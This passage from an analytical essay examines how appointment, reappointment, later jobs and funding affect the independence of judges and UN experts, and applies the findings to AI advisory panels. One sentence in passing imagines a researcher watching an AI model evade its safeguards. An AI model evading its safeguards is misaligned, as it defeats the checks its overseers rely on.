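None of these results shows whether members protect their own governments, because members do not vote on complaints against those governments. The UN's *Rules of Procedures of the Human Rights Committee Concerning Communications* (2012) exclude a member from considering any complaint against the state for which she was elected. A later version also excludes members who share the alleged victim's nationality.

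The rule removes the situation in which a government has most reason to pressure its expert. A member who would always have defended her own government could therefore appear unbiased in Shikhelman's data. Researchers can observe only whether members favour states that resemble their own.

Members' votes on other countries' cases may still involve their own governments' interests. A Dutch member cannot vote on a Dutch deportation, but a ruling against Canada creates a standard that lawyers can later use against the Netherlands. Almost all the immigration complaints were against OECD states, so members from those countries were helping to set rules that their own ministries would have to follow. Shikhelman thinks they may have acted as agents for their group of states in these cases. She allows for two motives, an honest belief in the legal result and a wish for reappointment or a seat on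 another international court. These are the motives of Ana and Ben, and the votes don't show which one a member had.

### Former officials

Shikhelman's earlier work found that members who had been officials or diplomats were less likely than their colleagues to vote for states, according to the summary in *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds*. Critics of members with government careers would predict the opposite.

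One possible reason is that someone who has drafted a ministry's replies to complaints knows what such replies leave out. Governments may also have nominated officials already known for defending human rights. Only 15 of the 57 members in the period had held a post in government or politics, so a few unusual people could account for much of the difference.

The finding is evidence against the idea that former officials sympathise with states in general. But because of the rule on home-state cases, it does not show whether they are loyal to the state they served. A retired ambassador could vote against twenty foreign governments and still be unwilling to embarrass his own. He might even vote against some of them because his old ministry dislikes them.

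Shikhelman's result may not apply to other committees either. Across the treaty bodies, an average of 44% of members have a background in the executive branch, according to the Geneva Academy's *New Paper Examines the Diversity in Membership*, and more than 80% of the Committee on Migrant Workers are government representatives. Unlike a retired diplomat, someone who still works for a government has a salary and a promotion to lose. Several members of the UN AI Panel, including Neznamov, have current ties to a state, so Shikhelman's result is a poor guide to how they will behave.

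### Judges who can vote for their own country

Votes at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, provide some of the missing evidence. Its judges may sit in cases involving their own country, and a state that has no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint one for the case. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, tested the court's votes statistically and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, found the same preference in cases from 2005 to 2016. Erik Voeten and Øyvind Stiansen studied the European Court of Human Rights, where a change in judges' terms makes it easier to isolate the effect of incentives.

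So when researchers can observe votes on the home state, they find partiality. It would be rash to assume that UN experts are free of it just because the Human Rights Committee's data contain no sign of it. But ICJ judges work under conditions that encourage partiality more than those of an expert panel. One country wins and another loses, often over territory or money, and a judge appointed by a state for a single case knows that the state expects her support.

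Posner and de Figueiredo also found strong evidence that judges favour states about as rich as their own, and weaker evidence that they favour states with similar political systems, languages or religions. Ma and Guo found that judges favour states that share their language. These results are harder to explain by loyalty. If a judge from one wealthy country favours another in a dispute over fishing waters, her own government may not care who wins.

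The newest study of the court, Dyevre's *Decision Making on the World Court* (2025), compares judges with their governments more directly. Dyevre placed each judge on a scale based on who disagreed with whom in the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023. He then compared the judges' positions with those of their home countries, which earlier research had estimated in a similar way from votes in the UN General Assembly. In both bodies, the main division was between pro-Western and anti-Western positions. Two judges were more likely to disagree when their countries were further apart politically, and judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to favour anti-Western states in court.

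Dyevre's result shows that a judge can vote in line with her government even when that government is not a party to the case. It does not show that geopolitics decides every case, because he left out unanimous votes and so studied only the questions that divide the court.

### Shared outlook

Judges and diplomats from one country may agree because they grew up with the same newspapers, studied at the same law schools and learned the same history. A judge could then vote much as her country's ambassador would have, even if her government left her entirely alone. Ana's case differs in that Norland searched for someone who agreed with it. A government whose views are common among its own lawyers could pick one at random and get a similar result.

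Shared outlook explains the immigration cases at least as well as Shikhelman's idea that members act as agents. A lawyer who has spent her career in a country with competent asylum tribunals has more reason to trust Canada's officials to judge whether a priest is telling the truth than does a lawyer from a country where officials lie in court. The dissent in *Shakeel* was about how far an international committee should defer to national authorities on the facts. Shikhelman did control for the accused state's human rights record, but in her models that record shifts every member's vote by the same amount, so they would not show whether OECD members give extra weight to a good record.

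She also suggests that people who have never lived with serious abuses may feel less sympathy for victims. Her own results count against this, because members from countries with good scores on torture, killings and disappearances were less likely to side with states, though many of those countries are in the OECD. She acknowledges that lack of experience cannot explain both findings.

A shared outlook can distort a committee's conclusions even when members hold it honestly. If half the members trust asylum officials because of where the members themselves trained, the committee may trust those officials too much. Shikhelman considers it troubling that almost half the members came from OECD states, and the concern applies whether those members were protecting their governments or sincerely agreed with them.

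### An experiment on arbitrators

Because governments choose their experts, historical votes alone can't show whether experts side with a government because it chose them or were chosen because they already agreed with it. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) separates these two explanations in arbitration, a private alternative to going to court in which each side normally appoints one of the arbitrators. Lawyers have long suspected these arbitrators of favouring whoever appointed them, but a company also looks for an arbitrator who is already sympathetic to its case.

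The researchers gave real arbitrators a short description of an imaginary dispute. They told some, chosen at random, that one of the parties had appointed them. The others had a blind appointment, meaning they did not know who had chosen them. All the arbitrators then said how the parties should divide the costs of the proceedings. Because the groups were random, they should have held similar views beforehand, so any systematic difference between their answers must come from the appointment.

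Puig describes the result in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*. Among 266 participants, those appointed by a party were about 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs onto the other side. That is a large effect for a single sentence to produce in an imaginary case, where participants had no fee and no client to please. Puig and Strezhnev call it an affiliation effect, a mental predisposition to favour the appointing party, and think it may affect even arbitrators who are trying to be neutral.

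This result differs from both Ana's case and Ben's. An expert may lean towards Norland because Norland picked her, even if she had no opinion on open models beforehand and wants nothing from the ministry afterwards. A wider pool of candidates or a non-renewable term might not change that. The experiment can't entirely rule out incentives, though, because arbitrators depend on repeat appointments and may have answered the survey as they would behave in their work.

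The experiment also has limits that matter for expert panels. Arbitrators have wide discretion in dividing costs, and the effect might be smaller on a question with a clear answer. It tested individuals, so it cannot show how much of the bias would survive discussion with colleagues. An arbitrator also knows that the other side has its own appointee, which may make her feel entitled to look after the side that appointed her.

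The Expert Advisory Panel is the AI panel most similar to this arrangement, because its members know they owe their seats to one government. Members of the UN AI Panel who had government backing owe their seats partly to the Secretary-General, so any affiliation effect should be weaker there.

### From verdicts to scientific judgements

In a legal case, each vote is for or against a named state. Members of an AI panel instead have to agree on how likely a harm is, how good the evidence is and how much space each risk deserves, and no named state gains or loses by these judgements. To apply Shikhelman's method to a sentence about open models, a researcher would have to decide which conclusion Norland prefers, and Norland's economics ministry and intelligence service might disagree about that. She would also need comparison cases in which Norland has no stake. Those would be hard to find for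 a country like the United States or China, because almost every finding about the leading models concerns their companies.

*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) tested whether scientists gave higher or lower ratings to published papers from the country where they worked. It found only very limited evidence of this national bias, using a model that allowed for raters from some countries being harsher than others and for the bias differing between countries.

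Scientists do not seem to favour their compatriots' work routinely, which is evidence against assuming that the ICJ results carry over to a scientific panel. But no government had nominated the raters or had much reason to care how they rated a paper, so the study shows how scientists behave when nobody is pressuring them. According to the study's title, ratings also depended more on the rater than on the paper. If scientists differ that much without any national bias, the discretion of whoever selects a panel matters even more.

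Scientific judgements are in one way better evidence of partiality than verdicts, because events can prove them wrong. No later event will show which vote in *Shakeel* was correct. But if a panel member insists that AI systems are years away from some dangerous ability and a company demonstrates it six months later, her colleagues will know she was wrong, and if her mistakes always suit her government, they may begin to wonder why. Outsiders can't make the same check, because the UN AI Panel does not publish its members' individual estimates.

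The Human Rights Committee's experience also suggests where to look for partiality on an AI panel. The clearest pattern there involved a group of states with a common interest, on a subject where nearly all the complaints were against that group. The equivalent for AI might be a division between members from countries that build the leading models and members from countries that only use them. The two groups could disagree about how to weigh the risks of slowing AI development against those of letting it continue, and each could think the other was protecting its government. Some of the disagreement would come from what members had seen, since a researcher in San Francisco may have watched a model evade its safeguards and one in Kampala may have watched a hospital go without software it could not afford.

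Careers abroad may weaken such a division. Many members of the Human Rights Committee had studied, taught or practised law abroad, usually in the West, and Shikhelman thinks this may help explain why their home states' records mattered so little. Members of the UN AI Panel who work outside their home countries may also be more independent of their governments. But if they have all absorbed the same assumptions about AI from the same laboratories and conferences, comparing members by nationality would not reveal that shared bias.

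## How reappointment and later jobs affect judgement

Until 2010, judges at the European Court of Human Rights served for six years and could seek another term. The court has one judge for each member state, who sits in the main cases against the state that nominated her. She could therefore be deciding whether her government had mistreated a prisoner while that government was deciding whether to nominate her again. This court's votes are a good place to look for experts like Ben, who side with a government because they want something from it.

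### Judges close to retirement

The court also had a compulsory retirement age of 70. A judge of 67 could not serve another full term and was probably not looking for a new career, but a judge of 48 needed either a second term or a job back home. If career worries affect votes, we would expect the younger judge to favour her government more than the older judge favours his.

*The Impartiality of International Judges* (Voeten, 2008) examined dissents at the European Court of Human Rights for several kinds of bias. It found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party to the case. It found no evidence that judges systematically favoured culturally or politically similar states. The strongest pattern was that judges differed in how far they thought the court should defer to governments, which had little to do with their careers.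 Judges from former socialist countries were more likely than others to find violations by their own governments. Voeten suggests that they wanted to correct injustices of a kind they knew well.

However, age is only a rough measure of career prospects. A 67-year-old judge has had longer to build a reputation, trained in a different period, and may have been just as willing to displease the ministry at 48. To rule out these explanations, a researcher needs to follow the same judge before and after her prospects change.

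### The reform of 2010

On 1 June 2010, a new protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights replaced the renewable six-year term for judges on the European Court of Human Rights with a single nine-year term. The change applied at once to judges already on the court, who gained extra time in office but lost the chance of reappointment. The judges had little influence over the date, because Russia had delayed the protocol for years by refusing to ratify it.

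A researcher can study how the chance of reappointment affects judges by comparing their votes before and after a court abolishes second terms. Suppose that before the reform, the judge from an invented country, Norland, votes for Norland in 40% of the cases against it, while her colleagues do so in 25% of those cases. After the reform, she votes for Norland in 30% of cases and her colleagues still do so in 25%, so her extra support for Norland has fallen from 15 percentage points to 5. She is the same judge, so a change in who was selected can't explain the fall, but losing the chance of a second term can.

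Stiansen's *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* found that judges who were serving when the reform came became significantly less likely to side with the state that had nominated them once they knew they could not return. The reform could have had little effect since, as Stiansen points out, judges with high reputations and settled legal views might not care about reappointment, and governments have other ways to reward or punish them. His result is the best evidence that some real judges behave like Ben.

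The same protocol also let single judges reject hopeless complaints and gave more of the repetitive cases to committees of three, so a different mix of cases may have reached the larger chambers. Comparing a judge with colleagues who hear the same case removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all. Stiansen's result also doesn't mean the favouritism disappeared. Any that remained could come from selection, a shared outlook or hopes of a different job.

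### What judges wrote about their own states

A vote shows which side a judge took but not how hard she was on her government. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, therefore analysed the arguments in judges' separate opinions before and after terms became non-renewable. After the change, judges wrote more opinions overall, criticised their own state in more of them and defended it in fewer. They were also more likely to describe a violation as part of a systemic problem, and to advise their own governments on how to carry out a judgement and protect rights better.

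Judges also wrote fewer opinions defending their home state. If the extra criticism had come only from judges writing more opinions of every kind, those should have increased too. The advice is also revealing. If a judge calls a violation an isolated mistake, the ministry can settle the matter by paying compensation, but if she calls it systemic, lawyers can cite her opinion in later cases.

These findings are weaker evidence than Stiansen's about what caused the change. New judges replaced older ones, and governments may have chosen differently when appointing someone for nine years. A judge's criticism of her government is also not necessarily a sign of independence, because she may belong to the opposition at home and have partisan reasons for it.

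### When governments cannot see the votes

Governments nominate judges to the Court of Justice of the European Union for six-year terms and can renew them without limit. The court protects its judges by not publishing votes or dissents, so a judge can rule against her own government without it finding out.

In *Shaping the Bench*, Hermansen and Naurin (2023) examined all 248 occasions up to 2020 on which a judge's term at the court ended and the government could keep or replace her. Governments kept the judge 73% of the time. Hermansen and Naurin used party manifestos to compare the economic policies of the government that first appointed the judge with those of the government deciding on her renewal. The further apart these policies were, the more likely the government was to replace the judge. The odds of replacement more than doubled when a social democratic prime minister had succeeded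 a conservative one, or the reverse.

Some judges leave at the end of a term because they want to retire, which could distort the result. The researchers controlled for age, length of service and falling attendance. They also looked at judges who resigned mid-term, when the government has no reappointment decision to make. Political distance had no detectable effect on those resignations, which supports the view that governments were behind the end-of-term departures.

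Secret voting therefore doesn't prevent a government from removing a judge for her politics, because the government can guess those from who appointed her. Secrecy does remove most of her incentive to vote as the government wishes, since she would get no credit for it. If Ben sat on this court, he would have little reason to give in to Norland, but Norland could still replace him with someone like Ana when his term came up for renewal.

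Governments also wanted judges who had influence with their colleagues. In the higher of the court's two divisions, where the president chooses which judge drafts each judgement, judges who had received many important cases were more likely to keep their seats. In the lower division, where such assignments reveal less about a judge's standing, important cases made no measurable difference. Judges elected by their colleagues to lead a chamber had about half an ordinary judge's odds of being replaced, although this estimate is less certain. Before 2003, judges took turns leading chambers, and leading one did not protect them from replacement.

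In the version published in the *Journal of Politics*, Hermansen and Naurin (2026) argue that these results challenge the belief that renewable terms reduce independence, because governments rely partly on the opinions of a judge's colleagues. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a good reputation in the court gives a judge some protection. Governments still remove judges for their politics, and the study measures who keeps a seat, not how judges decide cases. A judge who needs influential assignments also has a reason to please the court's president.

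Outside scrutiny has done little to limit governments' choices. Since 2010 a committee of senior judges has vetted every nominee to the EU court. By 2022, 28 of its 214 opinions had been unfavourable, all of them on new candidates, and the committee cannot make a government renominate a judge the government wants to drop. Governments seem to value their power to choose judges. When the court's lower division needed help with its caseload, the court and the European Commission proposed adding 12 judges and some legal clerks. The governments preferred to double the number of judges, at greater cost, so that each state would keep an equal number of seats.

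### The judicial trilemma

*The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), by Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, argues that an international court can fully have at most two of three properties: independence, accountability and transparency. Judges are independent if they can decide without worrying about what states will do to them. States hold judges accountable mainly by deciding whether to reappoint them. Transparency here means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. If a state can see a judge's votes and can also end her career at the court, she has a reason to vote as it wants. The court can protect her by hiding the votes, which reduces transparency, or by abolishing reappointment, which reduces accountability.

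| Court | Term | Can outsiders see individual votes? | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, before 2010 | Six years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | Nine years, once only | Yes | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Six years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Four years, renewable once | No | Transparency |
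| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Yes | Independence |

The trilemma fits Stiansen's findings well, because the Strasbourg judges became more independent once they could no longer be reappointed, while their votes stayed public. It fits the EU court less well, because secrecy there protects a judge's vote but not her job, and a government that replaces enough judges will eventually change the court's decisions.

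Formal rules can also matter less than politics. The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes one critic's examples of Colombia and Venezuela, where rules meant to protect judges may fail when governments or criminals are determined to pressure them. He also cited Costa Rica and Argentina, where courts with strong accountability still gained some independence. In *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, Hillman (2017) agrees that independence should come first but thinks the trilemma may leave out other influences on the trade-off. She served on the WTO Appellate Body from 2007 to 2011, and her own government, the United States, did not back her for a second term.

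### Two experts who lost their posts

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, became chair of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001, soon after George W. Bush became president, a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have Watson replaced. When his term ended in 2002, the US government did not renominate him and supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Watson stood anyway, but in April the IPCC's member governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to 49.

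Neither Washington nor Exxon dismissed Watson. He lost an election among governments in which the United States had one vote and many developing countries wanted a chair from among their own number. The memo shows what Exxon wanted, but it doesn't establish why the US government acted. Still, losing his own country's support was a serious handicap for Watson in the election.

If replacing Watson with Pachauri as chair was meant to make the IPCC milder, it failed. The panel judged it "likely" in its 2001 report, under Watson, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "very likely" in its 2007 report, under Pachauri. Hundreds of scientists write each assessment, and a new chair does not change the evidence. Replacing the chair could still have made some of those scientists more cautious, but the published text could not show that.

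The WTO case is clearer because the United States gave its reasons. Members of the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal for trade disputes, served four-year terms, renewable once. In May 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor. It could do this alone because WTO members make these appointments by consensus. The United States argued that several reports on appeals Chang had helped to decide went beyond what was needed to settle the dispute, and it criticised his questions at hearings.

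Three members hear each appeal, and the Appellate Body's reports do not identify who held which opinion. This anonymity did not protect Chang, whom the United States held responsible for reports he had produced with others. His colleagues protested publicly that linking a member's reappointment to particular cases would damage confidence in the body's independence. The United States argued that a government must be able to object when a tribunal exceeds its powers, and that reappointment was never automatic. That is a reasonable argument for accountability in general, but every remaining member who hoped for a second term had now learned which kinds of reasoning could prevent it.

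The United States later blocked all new appointments, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals. Watson could at least seek votes from other governments, whereas a single government's objection was enough to block Chang's reappointment.

### Jobs after the last term

A single non-renewable term means a government can't reward a judge with reappointment. It can also make other rewards, such as a later job, more important, because judges who finish their term before retirement age need other work. A judge who joins the European Court of Human Rights at 45 will be looking for work at 54, possibly in a country whose government she has just ruled against.

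Cilevičs (2014), in *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights*, traced the later careers of 30 recently retired judges from different states. He was reporting to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which elects the court's judges. Ten became national judges or ombudspersons, and eight worked in their national administrations, some of whom later became members of parliament or ministers. Six joined other international courts, three took posts in international organisations and at least four worked for a time as academics. In many countries the government has a say in who gets the national posts, and candidates for an international court usually need a nomination from their own state.

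Cilevičs also reported that some former judges had difficulty finding work, in extreme instances supposedly because they had been "insufficiently patriotic" in prominent cases against their own states. He feared that a serving judge who saw this happen to a predecessor might become more cautious. He worded this carefully, and a judge who fails to get a job can't easily prove that the ministry took revenge.

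A later survey suggests that such cases are uncommon. The Council of Europe's *Issues relating to judges of the European Court of Human Rights* (2024) includes answers from 20 former judges, only one of whom reported failing to find appropriate employment. Of 88 people who had considered applying to the court, 82 had no concerns about their careers after the term. But few former judges answered, and an average across Europe is weak evidence about the countries where retaliation is most likely. Fear of retaliation may also affect judges who would have found work.

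States can make judges less dependent on them by guaranteeing that they can return to their old jobs after serving on an international court. According to the Council of Europe, 31 of its 46 member states guarantee this to national judges, 31 to civil servants, and only nine to university professors. A judge with this guarantee still depends on her government for promotion, but not for a salary.

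Under a later protocol, candidates for the Strasbourg court must be under 65 when the Assembly asks for the list of nominees, so some can serve until 74 and then retire. Cilevičs opposed a minimum age, however, because in several former communist countries the younger candidates may have the most relevant training. The court suggested a 12-year term. The Council of Europe's human rights committee accepted in 2023 that this might strengthen independence, but it saw no convincing reason for the change and worried that a longer absence from a national career would discourage candidates.

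### How AI experts differ from judges

A Strasbourg judge leaves her old job, moves to France and lives on the court's salary. An expert on the UN AI Panel works part-time without pay and keeps her job at home. A second term would bring her prestige and access but no income, so she probably has less reason than a judge to compromise to get one. Because she keeps her job while she serves, she also doesn't have to win it back afterwards.

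A panel member's government can affect her career throughout her term. She may need a national research grant, a promotion at a state institute or a contract to advise a regulator, or she may hope to run the country's AI safety institute. A judge's government can offer her such things only after she has left office and stopped deciding cases.

Security clearances are a particular problem in AI. A government may keep test results secret if they show how a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power station. A researcher who works on these tests may need a clearance, and the government can refuse to renew it, often without a detailed explanation. If she lost it, she would keep her university post but lose access to the evidence that made her opinion valuable. Non-renewable terms on an international panel would not change the government's power over her clearance.

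Leading machine-learning researchers have an advantage that most human rights lawyers lack, because companies and foreign universities compete to hire them. A ministry that shuns one of these researchers may therefore do little harm to her career. But an expert who takes a company job becomes dependent on the company instead. Such jobs are also less open to the lawyers and social scientists on the panels, and to people who can't move abroad because of their families.

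Stiansen's estimate can't be used to predict how much limiting experts to a single term would change an AI panel, because it comes from full-time judges who had a valuable post to lose and were deciding cases against their own states. If reappointment is worth less to AI experts, ruling it out should have a smaller effect.

### When the AI experts' terms end

Current UN AI Panel members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The July 2025 draft of the founding resolution (UN General Assembly, 2025) describes members as "selected for a term of three years". That clause neither offers nor rules out a second term, so members can hope for one. The Assembly could settle the question if it reconsiders the panel's terms in 2027.

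If the United Nations repeats its 2026 procedure, a member who wants to stay will need the Secretary-General to list her and then the General Assembly to approve her. Her own government could support her or lobby against her, but it could not remove her by itself. António Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends in December 2026, so members don't yet know who would draw up the list in 2029. Governments have much more power over reappointment to the treaty bodies. Members of the Human Rights Committee, for instance, can stand for re-election only if their own governments renominate them.

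All 40 members of the UN AI Panel finish their terms on the same day, so everyone who wants to continue will be waiting to hear whether they are reappointed at the same time, probably while they work on the last report of the term. At the EU court, governments fill the seats in batches every three years, and half of each treaty body comes up for election every two years, so some members are always free of a pending decision. The Secretary-General could also replace the whole UN panel at once if governments disliked its work.

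The panel publishes no individual votes, so if members can be reappointed, its position would be close to the EU court's. Governments can still see who leads it. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs answer questions from the UN General Assembly up to twice a year. In Hermansen and Naurin's study, election by colleagues made governments more willing to keep a judge. Election might help a co-chair in the same way, but the Watson case shows that prominence can also make an expert a target.

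Members of the EU scientific panel who want a second two-year term will need the Commission to reappoint them by mid-2028. They may be deciding whether to issue an alert about a dangerous model when the Commission would rather avoid a dispute with the company. The Commission's staff in the secretariat may learn who pressed for an alert even if the public does not. Secrecy protects the EU court's judges because it keeps their votes from the governments that reappoint them. It would protect the panel's members much less because the Commission reappoints them and has staff in their secretariat.

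The International AI Safety Report has no comparable term for the government nominees on its Expert Advisory Panel. A government that dislikes its nominee's comments can presumably send someone else for the next edition. The Chair invites the report's writers, so a ministry that objects to a writer's work would have to pressure the Chair or use its influence over the writer's career at home.

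## Who pays the experts and their support staff

Most international panels pay their members little or nothing, so the experts need income from elsewhere. Someone must also pay for their travel and for the staff who organise meetings and prepare drafts. A government that employs an expert can refuse her time off to attend. If it pays for her travel, it can refuse to fund a trip, and if it funds the panel's staff, it can threaten to withdraw the money.

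### Unpaid experts and state salaries

Members of the treaty bodies receive no salary, according to the United Nations' *Handbook for Human Rights Treaty Body Members* (2015), though they spend 3 to 12 weeks a year in sessions and have other duties between them. Some of the treaties allow payment if the General Assembly approves it. Members of three committees, including the Human Rights Committee, used to receive a few thousand dollars a year, but in 2002 the Assembly cut this to a symbolic one dollar.

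A few thousand dollars never replaced a salary, so the cut probably changed little about who could afford to serve. A diplomat or a professor at a public university may keep her salary while in Geneva, but a lawyer in private practice loses her fees for those weeks and perhaps some clients. Unpaid work therefore favours candidates whose employers will give them the time off, and in many countries that employer is the state. This may help explain why 44% of treaty-body members have a background in the executive branch. But governments also nominate the members, and might well choose officials even if the post paid generously.

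A ministry can also tell a member who works for it that it needs her at work during the next session. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the ministry was short of staff or wanted to keep her away, which is one reason evidence of this kind of pressure is scarce. A retired member with a secure pension is much less vulnerable to it.

Money from the UN itself is harder for a government to exploit, because members' governments have no part in paying it and the amount depends on attendance rather than on what members say. The UN buys members' tickets and pays them a daily allowance for hotels, meals and other costs, at 140% of its normal rate for the city. Members sign a register every day and lose the allowance for any day they miss.

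### When the nominating state buys the ticket

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, by contrast, requires states to pay the expenses of the members they nominated to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf while those members work for it. The commission's 21 geologists, geophysicists and hydrographers assess how far a coastal state's rights over the seabed extend beyond 200 nautical miles, which can affect who may drill for oil or mine there. States elect them from among their own nationals, but the members serve "in their personal capacities", according to the United Nations' *Members of the Commission*.

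A member can therefore be legally independent but still need her ministry's help to get to New York. If a geologist on the commission caused trouble for the hypothetical Norland, it could keep her from attending by leaving her fare out of the budget.

UN records show that governments paid too little, but not that they withheld money as punishment. According to one UN account, states had not foreseen the commission's heavy workload or its cost, and before one election the commission warned that states nominating new members might not realise what they would have to pay. In 2009, according to a UN press release, the commission proposed a resolution specifying what governments owed, including air fares, medical insurance and compensation for lost income. The problem persisted, and after several medical emergencies the UN secretariat wrote to the nominating governments that many members had inadequate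 medical insurance or none, according to a later UN document.

Most of these failures to pay look like neglect. But a ministry that wanted to punish an expert could also withhold payment and blame the budget, so the records can't rule out deliberate pressure.

Poorer states can get help with their experts' expenses. The commission's chair raised the problem in 1999, and in October 2000 the General Assembly asked for a voluntary fund to cover travel and daily expenses for members from developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Voluntary fund to enable the participation of the members of the Commission*. Since 2015 the fund has also been able to reimburse travel medical insurance when it has enough money. Under the rules in the United Nations' *CLCS Trust Fund (Members)*, members can't apply for themselves. Their governments must apply through their diplomatic missions in New York,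 specifying the sessions and any support they will provide themselves. A government therefore still decides whether its expert can get funding, even when it doesn't pay for the travel.

The IPCC doesn't pay its authors. Its trust fund covers travel for authors from developing countries, while authors from rich countries rely on their governments or employers. Rich governments also pay for most of the technical support units, the small teams that help the authors produce each report. One of these units lost its funding when the United States pulled back from IPCC work in 2025.

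### Gifts to individual UN rapporteurs

Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate one country or one theme, such as privacy or the rights of migrants. They are also unpaid. Their coordination committee complained in a 2020 statement that they were bearing extra costs for internet access and childcare during the pandemic (Scoop, *The Coordination Committee of Special Procedures is gravely concerned*). The UN provides some staff, but many rapporteurs seek outside help with research, travel and assistants.

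A donor can support all the rapporteurs through the UN human rights office or earmark a gift for one of them. Earmarking lets a government influence what the UN investigates without speaking to any expert. If Norland pays for two assistants for the rapporteur on privacy and none for the rapporteur on migrants, the UN will probably produce more work on privacy. The rapporteur on privacy will also know that Norland pays her assistants.

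The most detailed figures come from a hostile source, the European Centre for Law and Justice, a conservative advocacy group that campaigns against the influence of private foundations on human rights bodies. *The Financing of UN Experts in the Special Procedures* (Puppinck and Bonneau, 2021) uses financial statements from the UN, the experts and the main foundations for 2015 to 2019. The UN's regular budget supplied nearly $68 million, and donors, mainly the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, gave almost $20 million more for the system as a whole. A few states also gave $14.6 million to 51 of the 121 experts, an average of about $286,000 for each recipient over the five years. Thirty-seven experts, some of whom may be among those 51, reported almost $11 million in payments that did not pass through the UN, mostly from private donors.

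By these figures, earmarked state gifts made up about 13% of the total. Puppinck and Bonneau warn that the statements were incomplete and often inconsistent, so all the amounts are approximate. The amounts also exclude gifts in kind, such as staff and offices, which 36 experts reported receiving.

Several experts objected to the report. A former special rapporteur wrote in *A dishonest attack on UN human rights mechanisms* (EJIL: Talk!) that Puppinck, when asking for an interview, had presented the project as a way to win more support for the rapporteurs. Puppinck and Bonneau themselves record that Martin Scheinin, one of the 28 experts they interviewed, complained that the report did not reflect his answers. The Geneva Observer asked in *An NGO takes a hard look at the funding* whether the group wanted more transparency or was trying to rein in the rapporteurs.

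The group's motives are a reason to check its figures, but they don't make the figures wrong. Many of the figures come from the UN's own disclosures. The group's argument that the money influences experts is much weaker, because donors often support people whose work they already admire. To show influence, the group would need evidence that experts changed their priorities or conclusions after gaining or losing funding.

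The European Union also gave $1.75 million in earmarked gifts to a joint project of three UN experts between 2016 and 2019, according to a question to the European Commission published by the European Parliament (2021). The question includes the claim that such gifts threaten the experts' independence, but that claim comes from the Strasbourg group's report, so the question is not separate evidence for it.

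### Donors and the Committee against Torture

The treaty bodies depend heavily on staff from the UN human rights office, who do research and draft the findings on each country. Members review these drafts, but the staff answer to the Secretary-General, not to the treaty bodies. The regular UN budget doesn't cover all the costs, so the office pays some of the staff with donations from states and others. A state under review may therefore be helping to fund the office that drafts the findings about it.

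Some governments have openly tied funding to how UN bodies treat their allies. In 2008 the George W. Bush administration announced that it would deduct the US share of the Human Rights Council's budget from its UN contribution because it thought the Council focused unfairly on an American ally. *When the targets are members and donors* (Kahn-Nisser, 2018) gives this example and tests whether such pressure affects the Committee against Torture.

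The committee divides its report on each country into positive points and points of concern. Kahn-Nisser used a computer program to count both in reports from 2002 to 2017, and checked the program against 114 documents coded by hand. Her main measure of how kindly the committee treated a country was the ratio of positive points to points of concern. She compared this ratio with how often the country voted in the General Assembly with the United States, the largest contributor to the UN budget. In her fuller models, she also controlled for political repression, media coverage, trade, wealth and other differences between countries.

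In all six of her models, countries that voted with the United States more often received kinder treatment. Voting with Russia or China made no measurable difference, which is evidence against the idea that the committee is wary of every great power. But in four of the models, the result for the United States is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

The size of the effect is also unclear. Kahn-Nisser compares a country that votes with the United States 81.5% of the time with one that does so 4% of the time. She reports that the first gets about 35 fewer criticisms for every positive point. The coefficient in the same model implies a much smaller gap, about 27 extra positive points for every 100 criticisms.

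Another weakness of her method is that counting points gives a finding of widespread torture the same weight as a complaint about training for prison guards. That might explain why, in some of the models, more repressive countries received less critical reports. The data also count years in which the committee published nothing on a country as zeros. In one model, she handles these zeros separately and still finds less criticism of countries that vote with the United States.

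Even a firm correlation would not show that committee members responded to money. They may simply share an outlook with countries that vote with the United States, and they are unpaid, so a cut in the American contribution would not change their pay. Money could influence the reports through the staff, who may worry about their jobs while preparing a draft. Kahn-Nisser points out that donations funded 60% of the UN human rights office's mandatory work, and that in 2013 the office warned that cuts would harm the treaty bodies' monitoring. However, she measured how countries voted, not how American payments changed or what the staff wrote.

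One of her examples fits the theory badly. She contrasts Ukraine, which the committee criticised little despite severe repression, with Japan, which it criticised extensively. Japan was about twice as likely as Ukraine to vote against the United States, but it was also the UN's second-largest contributor, so a committee worried about its budget would have had good reason to go easy on Japan.

Kahn-Nisser warns that her results do not prove cause and effect. Researchers could test the theory better by following one committee through a sudden cut in US funding, to see whether it became harsher on American allies once it had less money to lose. Her follow-up, *Contextualizing Donors' Interests* (2021), studied the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and found that countries with a US trade agreement received more criticism. She argues that the committee adjusts to what the United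 States wants in each policy area. That is possible, but if both kind and harsh reviews can count as serving the donor, almost any result would fit the theory.

### The UN AI Panel's donors and staff

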